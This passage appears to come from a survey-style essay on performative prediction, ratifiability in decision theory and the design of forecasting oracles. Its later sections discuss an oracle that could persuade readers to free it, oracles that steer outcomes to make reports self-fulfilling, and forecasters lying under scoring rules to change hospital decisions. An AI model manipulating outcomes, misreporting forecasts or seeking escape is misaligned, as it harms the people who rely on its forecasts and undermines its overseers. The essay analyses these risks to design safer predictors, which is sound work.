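For the quadratic score, the expert's expected lead in a single round is 2(pₜ − f(pₜ))², by the formula that showed why honest forecasts score best. The average lead therefore goes to zero if and only if the learner's average squared error does. Treutlein and Hudson prove the same equivalence for other strictly proper scores, under technical conditions that include a continuous response. The forecasts do not have to converge. For example, a newspaper that kept switching between a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of a bank run would have no regret if both forecasts were accurate when published.

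In the school's case, the expert announces 1 whenever the school publishes 1/2, and 0 whenever it publishes slightly more. The expert never makes an error, while the school's squared error is at least 0.25 in every round, whatever method it uses. The school can always eliminate the weaker kind of regret here, but doing so guarantees only that no fixed forecast would have done better. Eliminating the stricter kind would make the forecasts accurate, and the school cannot do this because the event has no accurate forecast.

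### The difficulty of finding a single stable model

Even when a stable model exists, it can be very hard to find. Retraining always finds one if ρ, which measures how strongly the data respond to the model, is below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when ρ is just above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. In a typical problem, a short computer program describes an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Given the start of one path, the task is to find an end. An end must exist because the network is finite, but following the path to it could take longer than the age of the universe. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point and finding a Nash equilibrium are both in PPAD. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is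 in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A fast method for finding stable models would therefore also give a fast way to find Nash equilibria in every game, and computer scientists think it unlikely that one exists.

The proof hides a hard problem inside a simple response. Let T be any continuous rule that turns one model into another, and suppose that deploying θ produces data at the point

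(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. Under squared error, the best fit to these data is that point itself, so θ is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. If λ is small, the data move almost in step with the model and ρ is barely above 1, but finding a stable model still means finding a fixed point of T. The cost is that a small λ also shrinks the visible error, so the closer ρ is to 1, the more precise an answer one must demand before the problem becomes hard. With a tolerance of 0.001 in Anagnostides and colleagues' measure, ρ need only be about 1.07. Their result holds even for squared error and data that depend on the model in a straight line.

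They also prove a limit without relying on unproven assumptions about computation. If a method can learn about the response only by deploying models and retraining, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. But they give an efficient algorithm for ρ extremely close to 1, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt.

None of this affects a forecaster who publishes a single probability and faces a continuous response. She can try 0.5, see whether the event happens more or less often than that, and then search the upper or lower half. Ten such trials narrow the location of a fixed point to an interval about 0.001 wide, if each trial lasts long enough to reveal the true frequency.

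In the cases where a single stable model is hard to find, Farina and Perdomo's method still produces a mixture of models whose instability shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, but simple no-regret learners reach a loose form of correlated equilibrium. However, an approximately stable mixture need not contain any model that is close to stable on its own, so it may not help someone who needs a single accurate predictor.

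### Policies with several steps

Mixtures can fail when a system takes a series of actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that results from deploying it. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that in some environments every mixture of policies falls short of stability by a fixed amount.

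In a simplified version of Mandal's example, a robot must pass two gates in a row, going left or right at each. In one building, left is safe at both gates and right destroys the robot. In another building, the reverse is true. An opponent studies the robot's policy and sends it to the building where it is less likely to get through. If the developer picks the policy at random from a mixture, the opponent responds to the policy that was picked.

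A robot that tosses a coin at each gate gets through either building a quarter of the time, and no policy does better in the building the opponent chooses for it. If a robot goes left with probability a at the first gate and b at the second, its chances of getting through the two buildings are ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). The product of these chances is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. But whatever mixture of policies the developer uses, the opponent chooses one of the buildings at least half the time. A robot that always went the safe way for that building would get through at least half the time against the same choices. Every mixture is therefore at least 25 percentage points worse than some single policy.

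With only one gate, the problem disappears. Policies very close to an even coin toss get through almost half the time, and the developer can mix them so that the opponent chooses each building equally often. No fixed policy would then do noticeably better. With a second gate, the chances of surviving each gate multiply, so a robot that hedges is less likely to survive with each added gate, while one that guesses the building correctly gets through them all.

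Mandal proves that a weaker property, local stability, is always achievable. It requires only that small changes to the policy bring no gain. In the two-gate example, suppose the robot uses a mixture of near-even policies and the opponent sends it to each building half the time. If the robot becomes one percentage point more likely to go left at the first gate, its chance of success rises by about half a point in one building and falls by about half a point in the other. The gain from always going left appears only when the robot changes its behaviour a great deal at both gates. A learner that improves its policy in small steps could therefore settle on such a mixture and never find the better policy.

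Full stability is approximately achievable if the policy has little influence on what happens after each action. Let ε be the most that deploying a policy can shift the next state's probabilities from those of some fixed environment, and let γ be the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. Mandal's method then produces mixtures that fall short of stability by at most γε/(1 − γ)³ in the long run, however the rewards respond to the policy. This guarantee can be weak, since with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001 it allows a shortfall of 0.9 when the highest possible total reward is 10. Mandal also proves that a learner with a limited number of trial runs cannot always get the shortfall below γε/(8(1 − γ)), which is about 0.001 for the same numbers.

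## Objections when a ratifiable option exists

Ratificationists can set *Death in Damascus* aside by limiting their rule to cases where some option is ratifiable. Critics reply that following the rule can be a mistake even in those cases. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow discusses a case that Skyrms published in 1984. A player may take one of three shells, F, G or H, after a perfect predictor has decided what to put under them. There is always $1 under F. If the predictor foresaw F, it left the other two empty. If it foresaw G, it put $9 under G and $10 under H, and if it foresaw H, it put $10 under G and $9 under H.

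| | Take F | Take G | Take H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to take F | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Supposing a decision to take G | $1 | $9 | $10 |
| Supposing a decision to take H | $1 | $10 | $9 |

A player who has decided on G would do better with H, and a player who has decided on H would do better with G. F is the only ratifiable option, so a ratificationist has to take $1 when G or H would have paid her $9.

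### Egan's smokers

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, ran into the same difficulty while looking for a replacement for causal theory. He argues that it is irrational to take whichever of two options you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He thinks causal theory recommends doing so in Murder Lesion, and also in a case where a man considers pressing a button that would kill all psychopaths. The man would like a world without psychopaths and doubts that he is one, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, replies that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute causal theory, Egan's cases don't either.

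In the published version of his paper (2007), Egan considers lexical ratificationism, a rule that ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, then ranks the options within each group by evidential expected utility. Neither option is ratifiable in Murder Lesion, so the second step decides the case. Deciding to shoot would be evidence that the woman would miss, so under this rule she should refrain.

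Egan abandoned the rule because of the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, an example he credits to the philosopher Anil Gupta. A man can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how certain lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would tend to be slightly better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers with cigars. Both would be much worse off if they didn't smoke. Non-smokers are best off as they are. With suitable numbers, the payoffs match those of the three shells, with not smoking in the place of F. Lexical ratificationism therefore forbids smoking, even though a man who smokes has good evidence that quitting would hurt him. Egan took the example to defeat every form of ratificationism.

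But Egan's own principle would be hard to extend to three options. A player who takes shell G confidently expects that H would have been better, and a player who takes H confidently expects that G would have been. A principle that forbade both would leave her with F. To avoid that result, Egan's principle has to consider how much better the other option would have been, and he does allow in a note that the stakes make a difference.

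The problem also arises between people. Skyrms mentions games, which he credits to Rabinowicz, whose only equilibrium consists of weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. These payoffs, with Row's first, have that structure:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
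| Bottom | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

At each corner, one player would gain by switching. If the players cannot randomise, middle and centre form the only Nash equilibrium. If the players also know enough about each other's reasoning, these are their only ratifiable options. Both players then get 0, although every corner would give each of them at least 1.

### Defending the rule

One reply, suggested by Schwarz, is to count states of indecision among an agent's options. Suppose the player is evenly undecided between G and H, and the predictor is equally likely to have foreseen either. Each of these shells is then worth $9.50 to her and F is still worth $1, so she has no reason to leave her state of indecision. That state is therefore ratifiable, and it is much better than taking F.

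As in *Death in Damascus*, this fails if the predictor can foresee how she will resolve her indecision. Schwarz later built a case around this weakness. A man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably foreseen where he will end up, even if he gets there through indecision. If Dionysos foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet the man in that city for a mildly unpleasant revel. If he foresaw Homs, he will release poison gas in the other two cities. Another god waits in Homs to torture anyone who comes.

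| | Go to Aleppo | Go to Damascus | Go to Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision for Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| Supposing a decision for Damascus | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Supposing a decision for Homs | −25 | −25 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable city, and the man will be tortured there. He could defend his choice as two-boxers defend theirs. Dionysos knew the man was rational and prepared the gas accordingly, so by the time the man chooses, torture is the best option available. Schwarz takes this defence seriously but is not sure he accepts it.

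He also sketches a solution, which is to evaluate sets of options as well as single ones. If we suppose that the man goes to either Aleppo or Damascus, each is worth −0.5 on average and Homs is worth −10, so the set of two cities is ratifiable. The man would find the best ratifiable set and choose from within it, even if no option in it is ratifiable by itself. The same procedure would discard shell F. It preserves the intuitive answer by letting the man do something he will wish he had not done, which a ratifiability requirement was supposed to prevent.

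A forecaster can face a choice like the three shells. Suppose a service may publish only 1%, 2% or 50% as the chance of a strike, and the union has foreseen the forecast and already acted. The true chance is 2% if the service has decided on 1%, 1% if it has decided on 2%, and 50% if it has decided on 50%. Only 50% is ratifiable. Deciding on 50% gives an expected quadratic score of 0.50, while deciding on either of the others gives at least 0.96.

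If the service wanted points, it would have the same complaint as the player who takes F, but its readers would not, because the 50% forecast is exactly right and the others are off by a percentage point. Readers may well prefer a world where strikes are rare, but the score does not measure that. If the event were a ceasefire holding, the high-scoring forecasts would accompany the worse outcome.

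### Choosing among ratifiable options

When several options are ratifiable, some can be much better than others. In Gallow's example Cake in Damascus, a traveller's fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted he would go. She tends to predict Damascus, so if he goes to Damascus, the cake is there with probability 0.9, but if he goes to Aleppo, the cake is in Aleppo with probability only 0.6. If the cake is worth 10, the values are as follows.

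| | Go to Aleppo | Go to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision for Aleppo | 6 | 4 |
| Supposing a decision for Damascus | 1 | 9 |

Both cities are ratifiable. If the traveller maximises causal expected utility given his present beliefs, his choice depends on what he expects to do. If he is 85% confident that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 5.25 and Damascus 4.75, so he should go to Aleppo. If his confidence is below 80%, he should go to Damascus.

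Rabinowicz would not use stability to settle the matter. In 1985 he thought it gave an agent some reason to choose an option, but by 1988 he no longer thought even that. Skyrms's model of deliberation does use stability, but the traveller's final choice still depends on where he starts. Starting from 85%, he becomes steadily more confident of Aleppo and ends up with a choice worth 6 when one worth 9 was available. Schwarz observes that agents who jump straight to the best equilibrium do better in such cases, but he objects that nothing seems to justify the jump, whereas each change of belief in Skyrms's model is driven by evidence.

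Gallow objects to giving starting beliefs this role at all. They need not be evidence about the cake. A traveller who follows evidential theory will go to Damascus whatever he expected beforehand, so his earlier confidence in Aleppo is no evidence of what his godmother foresaw. Starting beliefs can also depend on how one counts the options, so adding roads that make no difference to anything the traveller cares about can change what causal theory recommends. Suppose there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, and he thinks himself equally likely to take each road. His confidence in Aleppo is then five sixths, which is above 80%, so causal theory now recommends Aleppo.

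The obvious alternative is to rank the ratifiable options by their expected utility supposing one chooses them, which favours Damascus by 9 to 6. But this ranking can bring back what causal theorists dislike about one-boxing. Suppose the godmother also paid 20 into the traveller's bank account if she foresaw Aleppo. This adds 0.6 × 20 = 12 to the value of choosing Aleppo and 0.1 × 20 = 2 to that of choosing Damascus. Aleppo now leads by 18 to 11, although the traveller's choice does not affect how much money is in his account.

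The ranking is worse for a predictor, because it favours accurate forecasts that are close to certainty. Leaving the choice to retraining avoids that bias, but then the result depends on the first forecast. In the bank-run example, the bank ends up at the safer point only if the first forecast is below 0.6. The chance of this is 60% if the engineers draw that forecast uniformly from 0 to 1, but about 70% if they draw its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), uniformly from −1 to 1. As with the roads to Aleppo, a choice of description that should be irrelevant changes the result, and here it changes how likely the depositors' bank is to fail.

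### Accurate and disastrous

Even when there is only one accurate forecast, nothing in the definition of a fixed point limits how bad it can be. Suppose an AI forecasts how much money an investment fund will lose this year. Without a forecast the fund would lose $1 million. Nervous investors withdraw money when they read the forecast, and each million forecast adds $0.99 million to the loss. If the forecast is x million, the loss in millions is

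f(x) = 1 + 0.99x,

and the only fixed point is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The forecast has turned a loss of $1 million into one of $100 million. If each million forecast added $0.999 million, the fixed point would be $1 billion.

The convergence theorem for retraining offers no protection. Under squared error, ρ is 0.99 here, so full retraining always converges to the $100 million loss, whatever the starting point. The engineers would see nothing alarming on the way, because if they start from a forecast of 0, their forecasts are never wrong by more than $1 million. Each round looks like a small correction, but the corrections make the losses grow. If the engineers had kept publishing 0, their forecast would have been wrong by $1 million every year, and the fund would have lost only $1 million a year.

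These figures depend on withdrawals rising by almost as much as the forecast does. If each million forecast added only $0.1 million in withdrawals, the accurate forecast would be about $1.11 million, and publishing it would do little harm. Real investors also cannot withdraw more than they have. Arbitrarily bad fixed points are therefore a reason to measure the response before relying on stability, but they do not show that accurate public forecasts are usually harmful.

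### News that arrives with the choice

An agent normally gets the evidence her choice provides after she has made it, but under the ratifiability test she uses it beforehand. An example from Schwarz shows how much this can matter. An agent may open one of two opaque boxes, which a nearly perfect predictor has filled. If it predicted that she would open the black box, it put $2 in the black box and $1,000,000 in the white one. If it predicted that she would open the white box, it put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white one.

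| | Open the black box | Open the white box |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to open black | $2 | $1,000,000 |
| Supposing a decision to open white | $1,000 | $1 |

If she starts undecided and thinks each prediction is equally likely, the white box has an expected value of $500,000.50 and the black box $501. Given those beliefs, she should open the white box. But once she decides to open it, she should expect it to contain $1.

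One objection is that the ratifiability test applies to the wrong moment. She has not decided yet, so she does not have this information, and her actual evidence gives the white box an even chance of holding a million dollars. On this view, she should not give up that chance because of what she would believe later.

Causal theorists who care about stability answer that only the later moment counts. In a discussion below his 2021 essay, Schwarz imagines that he must choose between two acts tomorrow and knows he will learn tonight which is better. Both acts may look permissible today, but this has no practical importance, because he is not choosing today. Joyce (2012) relies on the same point in his reply to Egan. Gallow adds that the agent can work out in advance what deciding on the white box would reveal, so a theory that advises her to open it and then reverses itself has left out something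 she already knew.

She still has no ratifiable box. Evidential decision theory recommends the black one, because $2 is better than $1. Schwarz thinks this is as irrational as one-boxing, since an agent reaching for the black box is nearly certain that the white one holds a million dollars. He thinks she should remain undecided but lean strongly towards white. If the probability that the predictor predicted black is about 0.1%, each box has an expected payoff of about $999, so she has no reason to prefer either.

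Schwarz also adds a third option, opening neither box and receiving one cent. If the predictor foresaw this, it left both boxes empty. Opening neither box is now the only ratifiable act, even though opening either one would guarantee the agent at least a dollar. So a rule based on the right moment can still give the wrong answer.

The question of timing is easier for a published forecast. Readers use the forecast after it appears, so it has to be accurate then, which means it has to take into account the evidence or influence that comes with announcing it.

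Repeated retraining resembles deliberation, but its provisional answers can mislead people in a way that private deliberation does not. The traveller can lean towards Aleppo for a while without acting on it, whereas the crowdfunding site publishes every provisional forecast. Backers who read its first forecast of 0.9 got no help from the more accurate ones that came later.

### Degrees of ratifiability

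An ordinary ratifiability requirement treats an option that falls short by a cent like one that falls short by a million dollars. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives a case where this seems to matter. A man can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus, and Death has foreseen his choice. Surviving is worth 1,000 to him, and staying in Aleppo, where his family lives, is worth another 100 whether or not he survives. Neither option is ratifiable. A ratificationist could forbid both or permit both, but *Tournament Decision Theory* treats staying as the only sensible choice.

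David James Barnett's unpublished *Graded Ratifiability*, which Gallow describes, makes use of the size of the difference. To compare options A and B, suppose that the agent chooses A, and calculate how much better A then is than B:

U(A | A) − U(B | A).

This is A's margin over B, which is negative if A falls short of B. The agent then supposes that she chooses B and calculates B's margin over A in the same way. She should prefer the option with the larger margin. For the man with family in Aleppo, staying has a margin of 100 − 1,000 = −900 and going has a margin of 0 − 1,100 = −1,100, so he should stay.

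| Choice | One option's margin | The other option's margin | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: −$1,000 | Both boxes: $1,000 | Both boxes |
| Three shells, F against G | F: $1 | G: $8 | G |
| Cake in Damascus | Aleppo: 2 | Damascus: 8 | Damascus |
| Schwarz's two boxes | Black: −$999,998 | White: −$999 | White |
| Dionysos, Aleppo against Homs | Aleppo: 9 | Homs: 5 | Aleppo |

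This does well on the cases that are problems for ordinary ratificationism. It rejects shell F and recommends two-boxing, and its answers do not depend on what the agent expected to do. The godmother's payment into the bank account would not change its answers, because the money cancels out in the subtraction. But it sometimes recommends a terrible option. In a comment on Schwarz's essay, Gallow says that if the gas attack were worth −30 instead of −25, the man should go to Homs, since the margin there would rise to 10.

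With three or more options, Barnett's pairwise comparisons can be circular. Gallow imagines three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to have made either mistake. If it foresaw P, it put $50 in R. If it foresaw Q, it put $150 in P, and if it foresaw R, it put $100 in Q. P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15, where each figure is the difference between the two margins. An agent who followed all three comparisons would have circular preferences, which Gallow thinks are irrational. Gallow thinks the agent should instead accept the comparisons from strongest to weakest and drop any that would complete a circle. She would then drop the preference for R over P and choose P. *Tournament Decision Theory* also compares options in pairs and picks a winner from the overall results.

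Many causal theorists will not want to accept what Gallow's procedure recommends in a case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent receives the contents of whichever of two boxes she points to. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose. Its prediction is always correct if she points with her left hand, but correct only half the time if she uses her right hand, which costs her $1. She can expect $49 if she uses her right hand and will get nothing if she uses her left. Yet whatever the boxes contain, pointing to either one with her left hand would leave her $1 better off than pointing to the same box with her right. Gallow recommends the right hand, which conflicts with the principle that made two-boxing attractive, that one should not choose an act when another would be better in every state. Gallow replies that someone who uses her left hand is certain that the other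 box would have been much better, and that this is a stronger reason against using it.

Graded ratifiability does not carry over well to forecasts, because inaccurate forecasts can beat accurate ones under the quadratic score. Two accurate forecasts always tie, since each beats the other by 2(p − p′)² on the data that goes with it, and this removes the preference for near-certainty. The table applies Barnett's comparison to four forecasts in the version of the bank run where depositors act in advance. The true chance is 0.476 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.718 for a forecast of 0.7, while forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are exactly right.

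| Comparison | Margin of the preferred forecast | Margin of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 preferred to 0.7 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| 0.7 preferred to 0.1 | 0.763 | 0.720 |
| 0.1 preferred to 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.282 |
| 0.5 preferred to 0.9 | 0.358 | 0.320 |

The preferences form a cycle. If these were the only forecasts available, Gallow's procedure would drop the weakest preference, 0.9 over 0.7, and select 0.7. The newspaper would then print a slightly inaccurate forecast even though it could have printed either of two accurate ones.

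A forecaster has a simpler measure of how nearly ratifiable a forecast p is, namely the most that any rival could gain on the data from p. This is 2(p − f(p))², which is zero for an accurate forecast and grows with the error. This measure ranks both 0.1 and 0.9 above 0.7. It would be a poor guide for the player with the three shells, because it ranks F, which has no shortfall, above G, which falls short by $1 but is worth $8 more.

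### What a designer wants

Egan's three-option case is a serious objection to ratificationism as a theory of rational choice, but not to training a predictor that settles on ratifiable forecasts. The player who takes $1 from shell F has done badly by her own standards, because she wanted money. A forecasting service that publishes 50% gives up 0.46 points, but its designers introduced the score only to get accurate forecasts. They can accept a lower score without giving up anything they wanted.

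A designer who wanted the highest score would have no use for ratifiability. She should build the performatively optimal predictor, because she chooses a predictor before the public responds to it. She is like someone who can still become a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor examines her. A designer who builds a stable predictor instead does so because she does not want the score to influence which events happen.

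That reason does not help the fund's investors. They lose money because of an accurate forecast, even though the training method did not reward the predictor for making them poorer. Designers also still have to choose among several accurate forecasts, and if they let the score decide, they bring back the incentive they wanted to remove. Someone has to consider how each forecast would affect the people who read it, and whether to publish one at all.

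## Designing predictors that do not steer outcomes

A forecast that nobody reads cannot change the event it is about, so engineers can hide a few randomly chosen forecasts and train the predictor only on those. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call the result a counterfactual oracle, because it forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Other designs let the public respond to the forecast but do not reward the predictor for the effects of that response. Still others ask a question whose true answer does not depend on the forecast.

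### Learning from unread forecasts

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the oracle answers first, and a random draw decides whether people see the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, which they call an erasure, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

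Suppose the crowdfunding site hides its forecast for one campaign in a hundred, and 30% of campaigns succeed when backers see no forecast. The chance of success is still f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p when the forecast p is published, but it is always 0.3 when the forecast is hidden. The engineers score only the hidden forecasts, so the response function used in training is constant, and the term g(p)f′(p), which rewards influence, is zero everywhere. With this response function, the expected score S(p, 0.3) is highest at p = 0.3, so this forecast is both performatively stable and performatively optimal. The engineers could even use policy gradients or pick the best-scoring of several models without rewarding influence, because hidden forecasts have none.

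Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would work even for a superintelligent oracle, so they assumed that some possible answer would persuade its readers to set the oracle free. Under their scheme, the oracle's reward is zero whenever anyone reads its answer, so persuading readers does not increase its reward.

This design yields little training data. To estimate a 30% success rate with a standard error of one percentage point, the site needs about 2,100 hidden forecasts, which takes 210,000 campaigns if it hides one forecast in a hundred. Hiding one in ten would reduce that to 21,000 campaigns, but a tenth of backers would get no forecast. The published answers also depend entirely on what happens in the rare hidden cases. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is informative only if someone tries the treatment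 even when the answer stays hidden.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. One experiment tested this design on 26 fictional companies whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when no forecast was published. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of that original figure plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict the original profits almost perfectly, but its published forecasts were still wrong. For a company that would have made 6, it forecast 6 and the company made 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, because the company would then have made 10.5. A perfect counterfactual oracle would make the same errors, so they come from the design and not from poor training.

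Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers assume nobody reads them, which is false because someone who asks a question expects to read the answer. How much this matters depends on why people ask. A city that wants to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody prepared can use such a forecast, even though the city's own warning will make it wrong. A backer deciding where to put money needs the chance of success after people have read the forecast, which the site's 30% understates by five percentage points.

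*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so people can read every answer. The designers no longer observe what happens when nobody reads an answer, so they have to rely on the model to predict it correctly.

### When other oracles answer the same question

Erasing a forecast removes its influence only if people do not get the same information elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users never to ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. If the first oracle can anticipate that they will, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would follow this rule, since they would want answers to all their questions and could easily reword a question and ask it again.

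Competition between companies has the same effect. Suppose two crowdfunding sites cover the same campaigns, and each trains a counterfactual oracle, using its own random draws to decide when to hide the forecast. When the first site hides its forecast, backers nearly always see the second site's forecast p₂, so the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5p₂. The first oracle learns to announce that number, and the second learns to announce 0.2 + 0.5p₁. Both can be right only if they both announce 0.4, the fixed point the erasures were supposed to make irrelevant. In the bank-run example, two such oracles could settle together on 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The sites could prevent this by sharing their random draws, so that both forecasts are hidden at once, but the rivals would have to agree to that.

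Rubi and Johannes also consider having the oracle predict a world in which no oracle exists, but people in that world would have a strong incentive to build one. A world where oracles were impossible would avoid this problem, but it would be so unlike ours that forecasts about it might be of little use, and nobody knows how to train an oracle to make them. Rubi and Johannes suggest instead that the oracle predict what would happen if people read the forecasts of a simple forecaster with fixed answers. If the simple forecaster always said 0.3, the oracle would announce 0.35, and the true chance after publication would be 0.375. Adding a second oracle that predicts what would happen if people read the first one's forecast would repeat the step and bring the forecast closer to 0.4, much as retraining does.

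### Accepting the response

Stop-gradient training leaves the public's response in place but does not reward the forecaster for exploiting it. Treutlein and Hudson think an oracle trained this way could be reasonably safe if the only fixed point is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point would probably be safe. They prefer it to an oracle that maximises its score because it reports its beliefs and does not select among fixed points to serve a goal.

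For a single probability, engineers can check part of this condition by confirming that the slope of f is always below 1, which rules out two fixed points. But the investment fund that lost $100 million had a slope of 0.99 and only one fixed point, so engineers also have to check what would happen at that point.

Treutlein and Hudson warn that an oracle may optimise outcomes in order to find a fixed point, and that this could end badly. An oracle has little room to do this when it outputs a number between 0 and 1, but much more when it writes a report. Suppose a system drafts reports about a company and keeps revising until it finds one that would still be true after investors had read it. An alarming report could pass this test more easily than a balanced one, because it could frighten investors into selling and so make itself true. This requires no preference for the company's collapse,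 since the search stops at the first report that passes. Treutlein and Hudson therefore consider oracles safest when they forecast only what they cannot influence.

### Many small forecasters

A forecaster with little influence has little reason to misreport. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simplified prediction market in which the published forecast is a weighted average of many individual ones. Each forecaster maximises an ordinary proper score for its own forecast. If forecaster i has weight wᵢ, announces pᵢ in equilibrium, and the published average is m, then

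|f(m) − pᵢ| ≤ wᵢ × |f′(m) × g(pᵢ)/g′(pᵢ)|.

The right-hand side has the same form as the error of a single score-maximising forecaster, except for the weight. A forecaster with a hundredth of the weight has a hundredth of the influence, and the limit on its error shrinks accordingly. The table applies the result to the crowdfunding site, with equal weights and the quadratic score.

| Number of forecasters | Forecast each announces | True chance | Error in percentage points |
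|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.389 | 0.394 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.05 |

One large participant can make the published average inaccurate. Suppose one forecaster has 90% of the weight and ten others have 1% each. The large forecaster does best by announcing 0. The small ones announce about 0.21, which is almost exactly right, but the average is about 0.02. The small forecasters are a better guide than the average only while the public responds to the average. If readers followed the small forecasters instead, the public would be responding to different numbers and this calculation would no longer apply.

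The bound also assumes that each forecaster treats the others' forecasts as given. This is doubtful if the hundred forecasters are copies of one AI model. A copy that followed evidential decision theory would treat its own forecast as evidence of what the other 99 would announce. It would expect the average to move with its choice, and all hundred copies would announce 0. A market also doesn't help to choose among several fixed points, because it can settle near any stable one.

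### Forecasts for each option

Sometimes one can ask a question whose answer the forecast cannot change. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As with the school's cut-off, no single forecast is accurate. A forecast above 70% brings extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which denies the patient extra care.

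The unit could ask for two numbers instead, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. A prediction of 20% with extra care and 90% without it is accurate whatever the doctors then do. The doctors also learn how much the care helps, which is what they need to know.

Boeken and colleagues identify when this method can be used. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the variable it is conditioned on (here, the extra care), and nothing else may influence both that variable and the outcome. Such a variable separates the forecast from the outcome. They prove that if we know only which things influence which, and not how strongly, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed if and only if this separation holds. If a grim forecast made patients lose the will to recover, it would affect the outcome other than through care, and conditioning on care would not be enough. They acknowledge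 that separation may be hard to justify in practice.

A forecaster paid by score may not give an accurate forecast even when one exists. Under the quadratic score, if she gives the honest pair of forecasts, the doctors provide care and her expected score is 0.68. If she instead claims that the risk with care is 95%, the doctors withhold care, her 90% forecast for untreated patients is accurate, and her expected score is 0.82. The patient's risk of death rises from 20% to 90%. The hospital could not detect the false forecast from its records, because nobody received care.

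A forecaster may also gain by lying about the option that people do take. Suppose a fund aids only struggling firms whose forecast risk of failure with aid is at least 20%. One firm's true risk is 50% without aid and 10% with it. If the forecaster is honest, the firm gets no aid and she can expect a score of 0.50. If she puts the risk with aid at 20%, the firm gets the money and she can expect 0.80, although her forecast is ten percentage points too high. Boeken and colleagues use cases like this one to prove a general impossibility theorem. If a slightly false forecast of an easily predicted event can outscore an honest forecast of a hard one, the scoring rule cannot guarantee accuracy for every way forecasts might affect decisions. The quadratic and logarithmic scores both have this flaw.

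The first proposed remedy is to reward the forecaster according to the decision-maker's utility, with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, so that care has an expected value of 0.8 and no care 0.1. The bonus is half of an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the squared error. Honest forecasts then score 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 on average, while the false claim about care scores 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555. The bonus can never vary by more than 0.5, so it cannot make up for the loss of 0.7 in utility. To set the bonus, the designers must know that the options differ in value by more than the bonus can vary, and they must state the utilities correctly. They also give up on having a forecaster with no stake in the outcome, and must rely on having given it the right one.

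The other remedy is to penalise only the estimated error, as in their method for single forecasts. In the hospital, this does not make honesty about care strictly better. Honest and lying forecasters both have an expected penalty of zero, since the liar's forecast for the untreated patients is right. If the hospital sometimes uses each option whatever the forecasts say, every forecast can be tested. Boeken and colleagues show that in this case, with a separating variable and a model able to express the right answer, a single round of fitting yields accurate forecasts that are both performatively stable and, when judged by error alone, performatively optimal. However, some patients must then go without care that would probably save them.

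### Forecasters in competition

Hudson keeps the conditional questions and puts them to two or more forecasters. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. If forecasters 1 and 2 announce p₁ and p₂ for the option taken, and the true probability is q, the quadratic score gives the first an expected

S(p₁,q) − S(p₂,q) = 2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)².

The part of the score that rewarded predictable outcomes was the same for both forecasters, so it cancels. Only their errors remain.

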